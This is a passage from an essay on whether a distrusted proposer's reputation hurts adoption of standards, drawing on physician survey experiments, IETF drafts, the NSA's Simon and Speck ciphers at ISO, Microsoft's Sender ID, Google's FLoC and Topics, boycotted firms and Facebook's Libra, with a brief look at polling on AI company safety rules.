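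Each of 354 French general practitioners read one version and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Naming the company raised confidence by 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). Adding the conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 0.4). The researchers designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in confidence. Some doctors may also have assumed that a company had paid for the trial even when the summary didn't say so.

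The second experiment was more precise. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked Dutch psychiatrists to evaluate a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic, and 395 completed the survey. Half the versions disclosed funding from a fictional company. Separately, half reported that the new drug worked better than an existing one, and half that it didn't. Average credibility was 4.64 out of 10 with the funding disclosure and 4.76 without it, and the confidence interval rules out a penalty of more than about half a point. The psychiatrists rated the trial 0.81 points less credible when it favored the new drug, which shows that they could be suspicious of a trial.

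The psychiatrists also said they distrusted industry funding, giving an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a pharmaceutical company can influence study results. Yet those who held this view more strongly did not react more to the disclosure. People who tell a pollster they distrust an industry may not apply that distrust to a particular text, at least without a reminder.

| Experiment | Readers | Did they know it was about funding? | Effect of an industry label |
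| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 internists | Yes | 32% less likely to prescribe |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners | No | No significant change in confidence |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | No | No significant change in credibility |

Awareness of the purpose could plausibly explain the difference, but the studies also differed in country, specialty, materials and what they asked. The fictional company in the Dutch study also had no record of its own, so the label could only bring to mind the industry in general. A public fight over a standard is probably more like the first study, since opponents and journalists keep mentioning who proposed it. A dull technical rule proposed alongside many others may be closer to the French and Dutch studies.

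### Hidden names at a standards body

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that let devices communicate over the internet, accidentally ran a test of this kind on real proposals. Anyone can submit a draft, and participants discuss it on public email lists. A draft expires after six months unless its authors revise it or the IETF publishes it, and most drafts by individuals fail.

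The IETF announced each new draft by email with the authors' names. As submissions grew, its clerical staff began to replace some names with "et al.", mostly in the rush before meetings. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, treated this as a natural experiment because names were dropped almost at random, depending on how busy the staff were and not on how good or famous the authors were.

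They studied 3,719 individual submissions with two to five authors from 2000 to 2003. As a sign of status, they used whether any author had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job somewhat like editing a journal. Drafts from the busy periods might do worse for other reasons, such as hasty writing or a crowded agenda. So the researchers measured how much hiding a chair's name reduced the chance of publication and subtracted the drop for drafts without a chair. Their simplest model implies these publication rates:

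| Authors | Names in the announcement | Names hidden by "et al." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Include a working group chair | 15.5% | about 3.9% |
| No chair | 5.5% | about 0.5% |

The effect of the visible name is the difference between the two drops:

$$(15.5 - 3.9) - (5.5 - 0.5) = 6.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

Having a chair among the authors added 10 points when the name was visible, so the name itself accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage. The published version of the paper, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three-quarters. That share is surprisingly large for such a weak intervention, since every draft still listed all its authors on the front page.

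The estimate rests on few cases, however, because the staff hid a chair's name on only 127 of these drafts. At the rates in the table, the IETF would have published about 5 of them, compared with about 13 if the chairs' names had been visible and nothing else had changed, so the result depends on roughly eight missing publications. Simcoe and Waguespack also found the two-thirds figure when they measured status by how many documents the authors had already published through the IETF, which is somewhat reassuring. When they put both measures into one model, the effect of hiding past publications remained and the effect of hiding a chair disappeared. Readers may have cared more about an author's record than about whether the author was a chair, but the two are too closely correlated to be sure.

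The names seem to have mattered mainly because they drew attention. The IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts every week, averaging 23 pages each, and nobody could read them all closely. Drafts that showed a chair's name came up on more email lists, which gave their authors more feedback. The estimated effects on replies and revisions were also positive but less certain.

Working groups also had their own drafts, which they had often in effect commissioned, and the IETF published 47% of these. Hiding a chair's name on them made almost no difference. Drafts by higher-status authors were still published more often, but the announcement didn't cause this. Once a group had decided a topic deserved attention, participants presumably read the draft regardless of who had written it.

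The researchers also asked whether famous authors were held to a lower standard. If so, their published documents should have been worse than other people's and cited less. Later IETF documents cited them more, US patents cited them about as often as other people's, and the results for academic journals were unclear. The researchers tentatively concluded that the names carried useful information about quality.

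Unlike the other experiments, this one involves a real standards body making decisions. But it measures how much a respected name helps a proposal, and it includes no distrusted authors. A proposer without standing could do badly at the IETF because few people opened its draft. A large company with a terrible reputation rarely has that problem, because its proposals attract attention. Any harm from its name would have to come from what readers thought after they opened the text.

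### Programs with different sponsors

Evidence on companies themselves is weaker. In *Sponsorship matters* (2010), Darnall, Potoski and Prakash used data on nearly 300 organizations and 19 programs to examine which businesses join voluntary environmental programs. Some programs had government sponsors and others had industry sponsors, like that of Responsible Care. Businesses were more likely to join if their managers thought outside groups mattered for their environmental practices. The kind of program a business joined was related to which groups were pressuring it.

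This fits the idea that companies choose a sponsor partly for its name's effect on a particular audience. But the study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of the sponsor's name from other differences between the programs. A government program may have different rules, costs and benefits from an industry program, and the companies chose which to join. A proper test would offer similar companies the same rules under different sponsors.

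### The missing experiment on AI companies

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that varies which AI company backs a safety policy, although a less visible one may exist. The nearest evidence is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults. In it, 43% thought the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15% saw the two motives as equal, and 33% didn't know enough to judge.

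The same people in the Verasight poll strongly supported specific measures: 89% backed mandatory disclosure of safety test results, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% backed federal power to block a risky system. The poll can't show whether support for disclosure would fall if respondents learned that a particular company had proposed it. It might not fall, given that the Dutch psychiatrists' general distrust of industry didn't affect how they rated the text they read.

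People may also have only weak opinions about a particular company, or none. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model is safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. A company's name can't much change how people judge a proposal if they have no view of the company, but legislators and rival executives usually have one.

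The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could show people the same disclosure rule, credited at random to a frontier lab, one of its rivals, a government agency or nobody. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, they would need about 210 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 89% to 79% at the 5% significance level. All four versions together would need about half as many people as Verasight polled. Recruiting 210 legislators or regulators for each version would be much harder.

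### From pedestrians to boards and regulators

None of these studies put a distrusted company's proposal in front of a corporate board, a regulator or a legislature. How well the results apply to those adopters depends partly on how closely they read the text. A regulator may have months and a team of engineers to study a proposal that a pedestrian reads alone in a minute. The working group drafts suggest that a name matters less when people are going to study a proposal anyway. Professional skill alone is a weaker safeguard, since the physicians who recognized good methods still rated work lower when it carried an industry label.

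The relationship between the two sides probably also matters. Rival firms compete with the proposer, so the experiments with peace plans may be a better guide to their reactions than those with drug trials. A regulator is more like a physician, who isn't the company's enemy but knows that it has something to sell. Rivals and regulators both know the proposer far better than an experimental subject knows a fictional drug company. They may therefore rely less on a stereotype, or, if their dealings with the company have been bad, be more hostile than any label in a survey could make them. Officials also have reasons to avoid a proposer that have little to do with its text, such as how contact with a company facing a boycott would look.

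A drop in ratings changes a decision only if it takes support below the level needed to pass. If a legislature had voted as the pedestrians answered, the arms plan would have passed with 80% under the analysts' name and failed with 44% under Gorbachev's. But if the plan had started at 90%, the same 36-point loss would have left it with 54%, which is still enough to pass. A distrusted name is most dangerous to a proposal that was already close to failing. This is one reason that measurable drops in ratings are much more common than cases in which reputation alone defeated a standard.

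Finally, the survey participants had to rate a fixed text, whereas a real adopter can ask for changes. A board that distrusts the proposer might demand outside audits, a shorter trial period or a right to withdraw, and then sign. The proposer's reputation would then have led to terms that are less favorable to it, and perhaps better for everyone else.

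## Why rival firms and standards bodies refuse

In three disputes over internet security and privacy standards, distrustful adopters asked for changes and still refused to sign. The proposers were the US National Security Agency (NSA), Microsoft and Google. Adopters worried mainly about the NSA's past deception, Microsoft's legal terms and Google's market power. These standards are similar to safety standards because adopters of either kind have to rely on a technical text whose author probably knows more about its weaknesses than they do.

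### The NSA's ciphers and the memory of Dual EC

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data one fixed-size block at a time. The NSA started designing two of them, Simon and Speck, in 2011 and published them in 2013. Both were "lightweight", meaning they could run on devices with very little computing power. In 2014 the US delegation proposed adding them to a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The NSA told ISO that standardizing them would help the Defense Department buy secure equipment on the commercial market.

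Menn (2017), in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, reported for Reuters that many of the experts who had to approve the ciphers, from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel, worried that the NSA was promoting them because it knew how to break them. The precedent they had in mind was Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), an earlier NSA design.

Dual EC generated random numbers, which computers need in order to make keys that nobody can guess. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, $P$ and $Q$. At each step the generator held a secret number $s$. It released most of $sQ$ as its output and used $sP$ to make the next secret number. Normally nobody can work out $sP$ from $sQ$. But someone who chose the points could have picked them so that $P = eQ$ for some number $e$ that only they knew. They could then calculate

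$$e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP$$

and predict everything the generator produced from then on, including other people's keys.

According to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, ISO standardized Dual EC in November 2005. Two years later, mathematicians in private industry showed that it could hide a back door. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked internal agency documents. Menn recounts that in one, the NSA sought funding to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", and that others described how it had guided Dual EC through four ISO meetings. Reuters also reported that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include Dual EC in a kit that programmers around the world used. ISO withdrew its endorsement. Nobody has publicly produced the number $e$, so the back door is still a suspicion, though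 most cryptographers share it.

### Three close votes

The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Menn, "I don't trust the designers." A German delegate wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were very concerned. He asked how anyone could rely on algorithms from a source that had compromised ISO's security standards only a few years earlier.

Delegates also had complaints that would have applied to any proposer. The NSA had published the ciphers without a design rationale, an account of the attacks the designers tried and why they think the cipher resists them. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* calls a rationale practically mandatory for a new cipher, and adds that ISO had already standardized two other lightweight ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA. Even Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, told Menn there were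 legitimate questions about whether anyone needed Simon and Speck.

The NSA made some concessions. In 2016 it dropped the versions with 48-bit blocks. In the spring of 2017 it handed out a 22-page explanation of the design and agreed to drop every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits. Giving up the smaller versions was a sacrifice, because the ciphers' main selling point was efficiency and the NSA had always used those versions to demonstrate it.

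The proposal needed the support of at least two-thirds of the countries voting for or against it. It went to a ballot three times:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Summer 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Any of these results would have been different if one country had switched sides. The second ballot didn't settle the matter, because ISO also expects no "sustained opposition" on substantial issues, and the opponents had not given up. When the working group met in Wuhan, China, in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted for another draft and four abstained.

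### Did anyone find a flaw?

Nobody showed a practical way to break the full ciphers. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported them for that reason, although he told Menn that trust in US government participants was now "non-existent". The versions with 64-bit blocks had a known weakness shared by all ciphers with blocks that small, but the NSA had removed those versions.

The opponents' best technical argument concerned the safety margin. A block cipher repeats a simple operation over many rounds, and its margin is the share of those rounds that the best known attack doesn't reach. The NSA's designers said that every version had a margin above 25%, with an average of around 30%. ISO experts pieced together the numbers in the designers' own explanation and got between 12.5% and 27.8% for all but one version of Simon, and at most 18.2% for Speck. The designers replied that they had been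 too cautious about Simon. They had allowed for attacks reaching 50% more rounds than the simplest ones, and they now cut that allowance to 25%, citing published research and their own internal analysis. A cipher with a thin margin isn't necessarily broken, but it has less protection against an attack that only the NSA knows about, which is what the delegates feared.

The delegates asked the NSA whether, in 2013, it had known of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The agency's representatives refused to answer. In its written statement to ISO, the NSA did attest that it knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit either cipher. But an agency that was hiding one would have said the same thing, so the statement gave the delegates no evidence that none existed. A full derivation of the number of rounds would have been better evidence, because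 outsiders could have checked it.

Much of the public detail about these closed meetings comes from Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, who attended as experts and opposed the ciphers. They called a 2018 talk about the outcome *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*. Their description of the NSA's manner as adversarial therefore deserves more caution than the vote counts do. ISO's working group was more diplomatic when it canceled the project, saying that it was not judging the algorithms' security or quality, but that there was not enough confidence in them.

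Reputation alone does not explain the refusal. The text lacked a design rationale, and a university team that left one out would also have been asked for it. The delegates also had little reason to compromise, since they already had other lightweight ciphers. The timing was terrible only because the ciphers came out in the same year as Snowden's documents, so its effect is hard to separate from that of reputation.

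The NSA's reputation mainly changed how people interpreted the missing explanation. It might have been laziness in a team with no history of deception, but from the NSA it looked like concealment. Mitchell gave the agency's word no weight and judged the ciphers by the published attacks, as in the earlier illustration of low trust without suspected hostility. Dunkelman suspected that the agency had selected the ciphers because they were bad. The ballots were so close that distrust could decide them by changing only one or two countries' votes, and it probably did. That remains a judgment, because nobody proposed the same ciphers under another name.

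The ciphers did better elsewhere in ISO. In November 2018, seven months after the cancellation, ISO published two standards for using them in radio frequency identification (RFID) tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different subcommittee, which deals with automatic identification, was responsible for the Simon standard, which allows a variety of block sizes. ISO/IEC confirmed that standard in April 2024. The NSA's name seems to have mattered most to the cryptographers, who would have had to vouch for the ciphers in general use.

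### Sender ID and the license nobody could pass on

Email's design lets a sender put almost any address in the "from" line, which helps spammers and fraudsters. In 2004 a working group called MARID tried to agree on a remedy at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body where a respected author's name helped drafts get noticed. Microsoft proposed Sender ID, under which the owner of a domain would publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. A receiving server would search the top of each message for the address that appeared to be responsible for it, then check whether the message had come from a server on the list for that address's domain.

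Microsoft engineer Jim Lyon wrote the main draft of Sender ID with Meng Weng Wong, a co-author of the rival Sender Policy Framework (SPF). SPF used similar lists of authorized servers but checked a different address, the one the sending server announces before it transmits the message.

Microsoft had applied for patents that covered part of Sender ID. It offered a free license, but each developer had to sign an agreement with Microsoft and could not pass the rights on to anyone else. Open-source software depends on passing such rights on, because anyone who receives a program may change and redistribute it. In the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Position Regarding Sender ID* (2004), a lawyer for the Open Source Initiative also objected that contacting Microsoft for a license would reveal the plans of developers, some of whom were its competitors. Microsoft's patent applications weren't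 public until September 16, 2004, so for most of the debate nobody outside the company could tell how much they covered.

Apache, whose projects included the spam filter SpamAssassin, announced on September 2 that it would not implement Sender ID under this license. It had first raised its concerns in March, and the lawyer had been negotiating with Microsoft since July. On September 4, Debian's *DEPLOY* (2004) announced the same decision for the Debian operating system. Debian used Apache's letter as a starting point but said it had reached its decision independently.

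Commercial firms had doubts as well. According to the Cover Pages (2004), an online archive of standards news, the internet provider EarthLink complained that Microsoft had disclosed its terms late and incompletely. AOL withdrew its support in mid-September but planned to keep publishing the lists that Sender ID needed. On September 22 the IETF closed MARID. In its notice, the IETF blamed basic technical disagreements that months of discussion hadn't resolved, and said that the need to evaluate patents and licenses had made them harder to settle. The group might therefore have failed even without the license dispute.

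Some participants distrusted Microsoft. Yakov Shafranovich, a former co-chair of a related research group, accused the company of taking an idea that others were developing in the open and adding a patent to it. But Apache and Debian objected to terms that would have been unacceptable from anyone. Both said that no company should own rights over core internet infrastructure. The following year Apache raised a similar objection to another standard, WS-Security, whose licensors were Microsoft and IBM.

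The Apache Software Foundation also said it would accept Sender ID if Microsoft gave the patents to a nonprofit, such as the Internet Society, that would license them openly. Apache would probably not have made that offer if it had suspected a trap in the technology itself. It is less clear why Microsoft didn't accept. One participant, Matt Sergeant, wrote that a Microsoft employee had thought it reasonable to give the patents to the IETF but said that Bill Gates had vetoed the idea. That account is secondhand, and the Cover Pages only reproduce Sergeant's message.

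The text (if it includes the license) and the adopters' interests explain most of this refusal. Apache and Debian could not have signed the license without breaking the rules their own software depended on. Timing contributed a little, since MARID had a very tight schedule and Apache complained about the rush. Microsoft's reputation probably made people less willing to trust it about patents they couldn't see, but it isn't needed to explain why the open-source groups refused.

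### What happened to SPF

The IETF published both SPF and Sender ID in 2006 as experiments and asked people to see which worked. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012) reported two surveys. Among the million most popular domains, about 40% had published SPF records, and less than 1% had records that specified Sender ID's method. Among about 278,000 domains seen in email traffic, the figures were 54% and less than 3%.

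Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the refusal. In a sample of about 150,000 messages, the two methods agreed more than 95% of the time. Hotmail, Microsoft's own email service, found around 80% agreement across billions of messages. None of the data showed either method to be substantially more accurate.

SPF differed from Sender ID in more than lacking Microsoft's name and license. It already had a substantial and growing base of users before it came to the IETF, and a domain owner who had set it up had little reason to add a second system that usually gave the same result. The license did affect which software was available. A website that tracked Sender ID software listed 13 commercial products and no free open-source ones, while SPF had both kinds. But Kucherawy concluded that a lack of software had not determined which method people chose.

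### Google's plan to replace cookies

A company that runs ads on a website can place a third-party cookie, a small piece of text, in the visitor's browser. The cookie lets the company recognize the same browser on other sites and build a profile of its user. Google planned to replace these cookies in its Chrome browser with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox.

One of the first tools was Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC. The browser would assign each user to a cohort of probably thousands of people with similar browsing habits. Websites and advertisers would see the cohort's number instead of an individual's history. Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC* called the idea compelling but found several problems. Suppose a cohort has 10,000 members, and a tracker can sort browsers into 8,000 groups by features such as language and operating system. If the members are spread evenly,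 each group contains

$$\frac{10{,}000}{8{,}000} = 1.25$$

members of that cohort on average, which is close to identifying individuals. Cohorts would also change about once a week, so a site that recognized a returning visitor could narrow things down further. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought that Google might be able to fix these problems.

Other browser makers refused to support Google's FLoC. In *Why Brave Disables FLoC*, Snyder and Eich pointed out that a pharmacy's website already has the name of anyone with an account there, and FLoC would also tell it about their other interests. They called Google's comparison with existing cookies "misleading" and "self-serving". Brave has its own advertising system, so it wasn't a disinterested critic. Vivaldi said it would disable FLoC "no matter how it is implemented", and argued that Google would learn the most from each cohort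 number because it controlled the most advertising space. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft, Vivaldi, Mozilla, and Brave turn down Google's FLoC*, Google seemed to be the only browser maker that planned to use it.

Vivaldi said that no company should be allowed to build profiles of people, even with their consent, so it would presumably have refused the same system from anyone. Its promise to refuse every version was therefore probably not reactive devaluation, although it sounds like it.

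A simpler reason for the refusals is that FLoC would have affected each browser's users differently. Chrome still allowed third-party cookies, so replacing them with cohorts could make its users' browsing more private. Brave had never sent such cookies, and Firefox had a feature to stop trackers from using them to follow people between sites. FLoC would have given sites an additional way to learn about Brave and Firefox users. Google and its rivals could therefore have agreed on every technical fact about FLoC and still disagreed about adopting it.

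Google dropped FLoC in early 2022. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (2022), a later study of the proposal, notes that Google gave little explanation. The replacement, Topics, revealed less. Each week Chrome would pick a user's five main interests from a public list of about 350, and an ad company on a given site could learn up to three, one for each of the past three weeks. By Google's estimate, a topic carried about 8 bits of information, enough to distinguish a few hundred values, while a FLoC cohort carried about 16, enough to distinguish roughly 65,000.

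Google had addressed some of the criticism of Topics, but in January 2023 the Technical Architecture Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a leading standards body for the web, still did not want the proposal to proceed. The group appreciated Google's efforts but thought that Topics would preserve inappropriate surveillance (Guy, 2023). A month later, Google's Michael Kleber acknowledged that Topics in its current form was unlikely to win support from multiple browsers or to advance as a W3C standard, and also cited the negative responses from Mozilla and from WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari (Kleber, 2023). The Chrome team recorded both objections in its *Intent to Ship* notice and released Topics anyway.

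### Binding promises to a regulator

Microsoft had needed other companies to run Sender ID on their mail servers, but Google could put its tools into Chrome by itself. Advertising companies and publishers feared that power because they relied on third-party cookies to compete with Google, which could learn directly about its many logged-in users. If Google removed the cookies, it might raise its rivals' costs in the name of privacy.

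After complaints in 2020, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Google. The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) reports that publishers lost significant revenue in the short run when they couldn't sell personalized ads but their competitors could, based on UK data from a randomized trial that Google had run.

The CMA (2025) later wrote that other companies also lacked confidence in Google's stated intentions, partly because of Google's commercial incentives and partly because of the lack of independent scrutiny. This differs from the distrust the NSA faced because the CMA's explanation didn't rely on an earlier broken promise. A company with a spotless record but the same incentives would have worried competitors too.

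Google responded with commitments that became legally binding in February 2022 for a six-year term, and the CMA dropped its investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law. Google promised not to design the tools to favor its own advertising business and not to combine certain kinds of user data to target ads. It also agreed to consult other companies, publish test results, and wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could resume its investigation if problems remained. A monitoring trustee approved by the CMA would check compliance.

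The commitments gave outsiders a way to check Google's promises, but they couldn't make the tools work well. In tests, publishers earned materially less with the tools than with cookies. In July 2024 Google abandoned its plan to remove the cookies and said it would ask users to choose. In April 2025 it dropped that idea too. The CMA then proposed to end the commitments, and all 15 respondents to its consultation objected. Some feared Google would change its mind again. The CMA released Google anyway in October 2025, because its concerns had depended on Google removing the cookies.

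On the same day, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire Topics and most of the other tools, citing low adoption. Fewer than 20% of sites, for example, had adopted the auctions meant to let advertisers reach people who had visited the advertisers' websites. This low adoption isn't good evidence of distrust, because once Google decided to keep the cookies, few companies had a reason to pay for a replacement that earned less.

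According to Chavez, CHIPS, which makes cookies more private and secure, and FedCM, which streamlines logging in to websites, had seen broad adoption and had support from other browsers. This is probably the best evidence against blaming Google's reputation for the failure of FLoC and Topics, because the same rivals accepted Google's proposals when they didn't involve telling advertisers what a user was interested in. Google's market power explains why the CMA insisted on supervision, but the browser makers seem to have refused mostly because of the content of the proposals and the interests of their own users.

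### Which concessions would have worked

| Refuser | Main fear | Concession that could have met it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponents of Simon and Speck at ISO | A weakness known only to the NSA | A checkable account of the design, and perhaps a larger safety margin |
| Apache and Debian | Patent terms that blocked redistribution | An open license, or patents held by a nonprofit |
| Mozilla | Cohorts that exposed individuals | A redesign, though it also rejected Topics |
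| Vivaldi | Profiling of any kind | None that kept the purpose of FLoC |
| Advertising companies and publishers | Google favoring itself | Binding rules with an outside monitor |

Microsoft faced the fear that was easiest to address. It could have satisfied Apache by revising a legal document as Apache had specified, without changing the technology or persuading anyone of its good intentions.

The NSA's problem was much harder, because nobody can prove that they don't know a secret attack. Its largest concession was to drop the small versions, which dealt with a weakness that any cipher with small blocks has but not with the suspicion of a hidden weakness. The agency could have let independent cryptographers choose the number of rounds. More rounds would have made the ciphers slower but protected users against some attacks that outsiders hadn't discovered. Delegates like Dunkelman might still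 have voted no, but the agency had to win over only one or two countries.

Google made the most elaborate concession, aimed at the advertising industry. It offered equal access to information about users' interests, which was valuable to a competing ad company but not to a browser maker that didn't want advertisers to have this information at all.

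## Why regulators and legislators keep their distance

A senator who thinks a disliked company's plan is sound can still lose votes by supporting it. An opponent can name the company in an advertisement, and voters may see regulatory capture regardless of what the plan would do. The cryptographers who voted on the NSA's ciphers probably worried less about this, since few voters follow ISO committees.

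In the earlier illustration, an adopter gained $10q - 4$ on average by accepting a standard, where $q$ is the probability that the standard is good. Suppose an official also pays a price $r$, on the same scale, for being seen on the company's side. The official then accepts only if

$$10q - 4 - r > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{4 + r}{10}$$

If $r$ is 3, the standard needs a $q$ above 0.7, so the text that passed an outside review with $q = 0.71$ barely qualifies. If $r$ is above 6, the official refuses even when certain that the standard is good. A company can raise $q$ with audits and test results, but these don't lower $r$ unless voters hear about them and care.

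### What happens to boycotted companies

McDonnell and Werner (2016), in *Blacklisted Businesses*, looked for this effect in how politicians treat companies that activists have boycotted. They call the underlying worry associative risk, a politician's perceived chance of being damaged merely by a link to a disreputable company. An earlier version of the study, *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015), covers only campaign contributions but describes the method in detail.

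The two researchers searched the six largest US newspapers from 1990 to 2007 and found 213 boycotts of 253 publicly traded companies. Full financial data existed for 203 of these. They matched each one with a company that had not faced a boycott, in the same industry and of similar size and rank in *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies. They then compared the quarter before the boycott with the quarter after it.

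Their main measure was the share of a company's contributions that politicians gave back. These contributions come from a political action committee, a fund in the company's name that executives and shareholders pay into. Before the boycotts, politicians refunded about 2.2% of the boycotted companies' money. Afterward, the refunded share rose by 1.6 percentage points relative to the matched companies. McDonnell accurately described this as almost a doubling, but politicians still kept more than 95% of the money.

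The published study also found that boycotted companies received fewer invitations to appear at congressional hearings and fewer government contracts. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that the lost contracts were worth roughly $167 million in one quarter. Contracts vary widely in size, so that figure may not be typical for a company. She also said that the disruption to contributions came mainly from Democrats, perhaps because voters already expect Republicans to be close to business.

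The draft breaks down the increase in refunds by type of boycott, in percentage points:

| Condition | Increase if it held | Increase if it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least two articles in the six newspapers | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Issue on Gallup's list of the country's most important problems | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Company missing from *Fortune*'s list | 2.9 | 0.9 |

McDonnell and Werner kept these three conditions in the published version. They fit the theory, since a link to a company should hurt a politician more when people are paying attention. In each row of the draft's results, the first number is statistically significant and the second isn't, but that doesn't establish that the two differ. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, none of the three differences is significant at the 5% level.

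Giving in to the activists didn't clearly help companies, possibly because a concession confirms the accusation. Refunds rose by about 2.4 points for companies that conceded and 0.8 points for those that didn't, but only about a quarter of the companies conceded, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual level.

The comparison with matched companies rules out explanations that would affect both groups, such as an approaching election, but politicians may still have been reacting to whatever caused the boycott. If newspapers report that a company's suppliers use child labor, a senator might return the company's donations even if no activist calls for a boycott. This hardly matters if the question is whether a bad reputation drives officials away, because it does in both cases. It matters more for the contracts, because an agency might cancel one over the company's poor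 work.

A bigger gap is that none of the three outcomes is a decision about a proposal. Invitations to testify come closest, because a company that can't explain its standard to a committee loses one of its best chances of getting it adopted. The draft also cites Hiatt and Park (2013), who studied regulators' actual decisions and found that protests against genetically modified plants made regulators less likely to approve the plants and more likely to rely on signals such as the support of powerful companies in the industry.

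Politicians may also be avoiding only the visible ties. A follow-up study, *Into the Dark* (McDonnell and Werner, 2017), found that after a boycott, a company's committee gave less, while its chief executive personally gave more and the company spent more on lobbying. Werner told Brooks, in *Q&A*, that some executives' family members showed a similar pattern. US law at the time required companies to disclose lobbying only every six months and in very general terms. So a distrusted company might still get its ideas to a legislator in private, but it would have trouble getting that legislator's public support. A company that publicly proposes an industry-wide standard is asking for something closer to public support.

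### Libra and the price of membership

On June 18, 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency for payments around the world. It was to be a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady value, and would be tied to a basket of currencies that included the dollar and the euro. An association based in Switzerland would run it. Facebook had recruited 27 other members, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe, Uber and Spotify, and hoped for more than 100 by the planned launch in early 2020.

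Like a collective safety standard, Libra needed other companies willing to follow common rules and regulators willing to let them, though it was a product and safety wasn't its purpose.

Two weeks later, Democratic leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2019) asked Facebook and its partners to stop work while Congress held hearings. They worried that Libra could rival the dollar, help money launderers and become too big to fail. They wrote that Facebook's "troubled past" made these risks even more glaring. Their main example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the private data of more than 50 million Facebook users. Facebook expected to pay the Federal Trade Commission up to $5 billion in fines.

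At a Senate hearing that year, Democratic Senator Brian Schatz separated the idea from the company proposing it. According to Gerard, a harsh critic of Libra, Schatz told Facebook that it was arguing for cryptocurrency in general, and added, "The question is: why Facebook? And before you've fixed your other stuff."

In October, Schatz and Senator Sherrod Brown wrote to the chief executives of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Brown Warn Payments Providers Of Risks With Libra Association*). The senators said Facebook had no clear plan to keep criminals and terrorists from using the Libra currency, and that it answered questions from Congress by passing the responsibility on to the Libra Association's members. They also wrote that Facebook had failed to control disinformation, fraud and privacy violations on its own platform, and that its weaknesses could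 become its partners'.

The senators then warned that companies that took on Libra could expect "a high level of scrutiny" from regulators on *all* their payment activities, including those unrelated to Libra. For Visa, whose main business is payments, even a small chance of this could outweigh anything it hoped to gain from an experimental currency. The warning also applied regardless of how well Facebook designed Libra. In terms of the illustration, the senators had imposed a separate penalty $r$ on the association's members.

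PayPal had already left Facebook's Libra project when Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, eBay and the Latin American payment company Mercado Pago quit on October 11, days before the members were due to sign a charter. On October 14, Booking Holdings became the seventh company to leave, according to CoinDesk's *Visa, Mastercard, eBay, Stripe Follow PayPal in Quitting Facebook's Libra Project* (2019). Twenty of the original 27 partners remained.

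None of the statements collected in *Facebook's Libra Coalition Craters* (Roberts and Hackett, 2019) criticized Facebook. Visa said its final decision would depend partly on whether the association could satisfy regulators. eBay wanted to concentrate on its own payment service. Stripe said it might work with the association later. The Financial Times blamed political pressure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Big blow to Facebook's Libra* (2019). That seems right, but the senators' letter can't be the whole explanation, because four of the seven companies that left hadn't received it. Fortune (2019) reported that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who served a Republican president, also took responsibility for scaring members off.

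The departures deprived Facebook of partners who knew how to run a payment system and made it harder to present Libra as anything other than a Facebook project. Some of the remaining members had ties to Facebook through their boards or investors. When Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified on October 23, lawmakers responded best to his argument that the United States might fall behind China in digital currency. Fortune (2019) reported that several agreed about the danger but didn't think a currency led by Facebook was the answer.

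### A better design and the same sponsor

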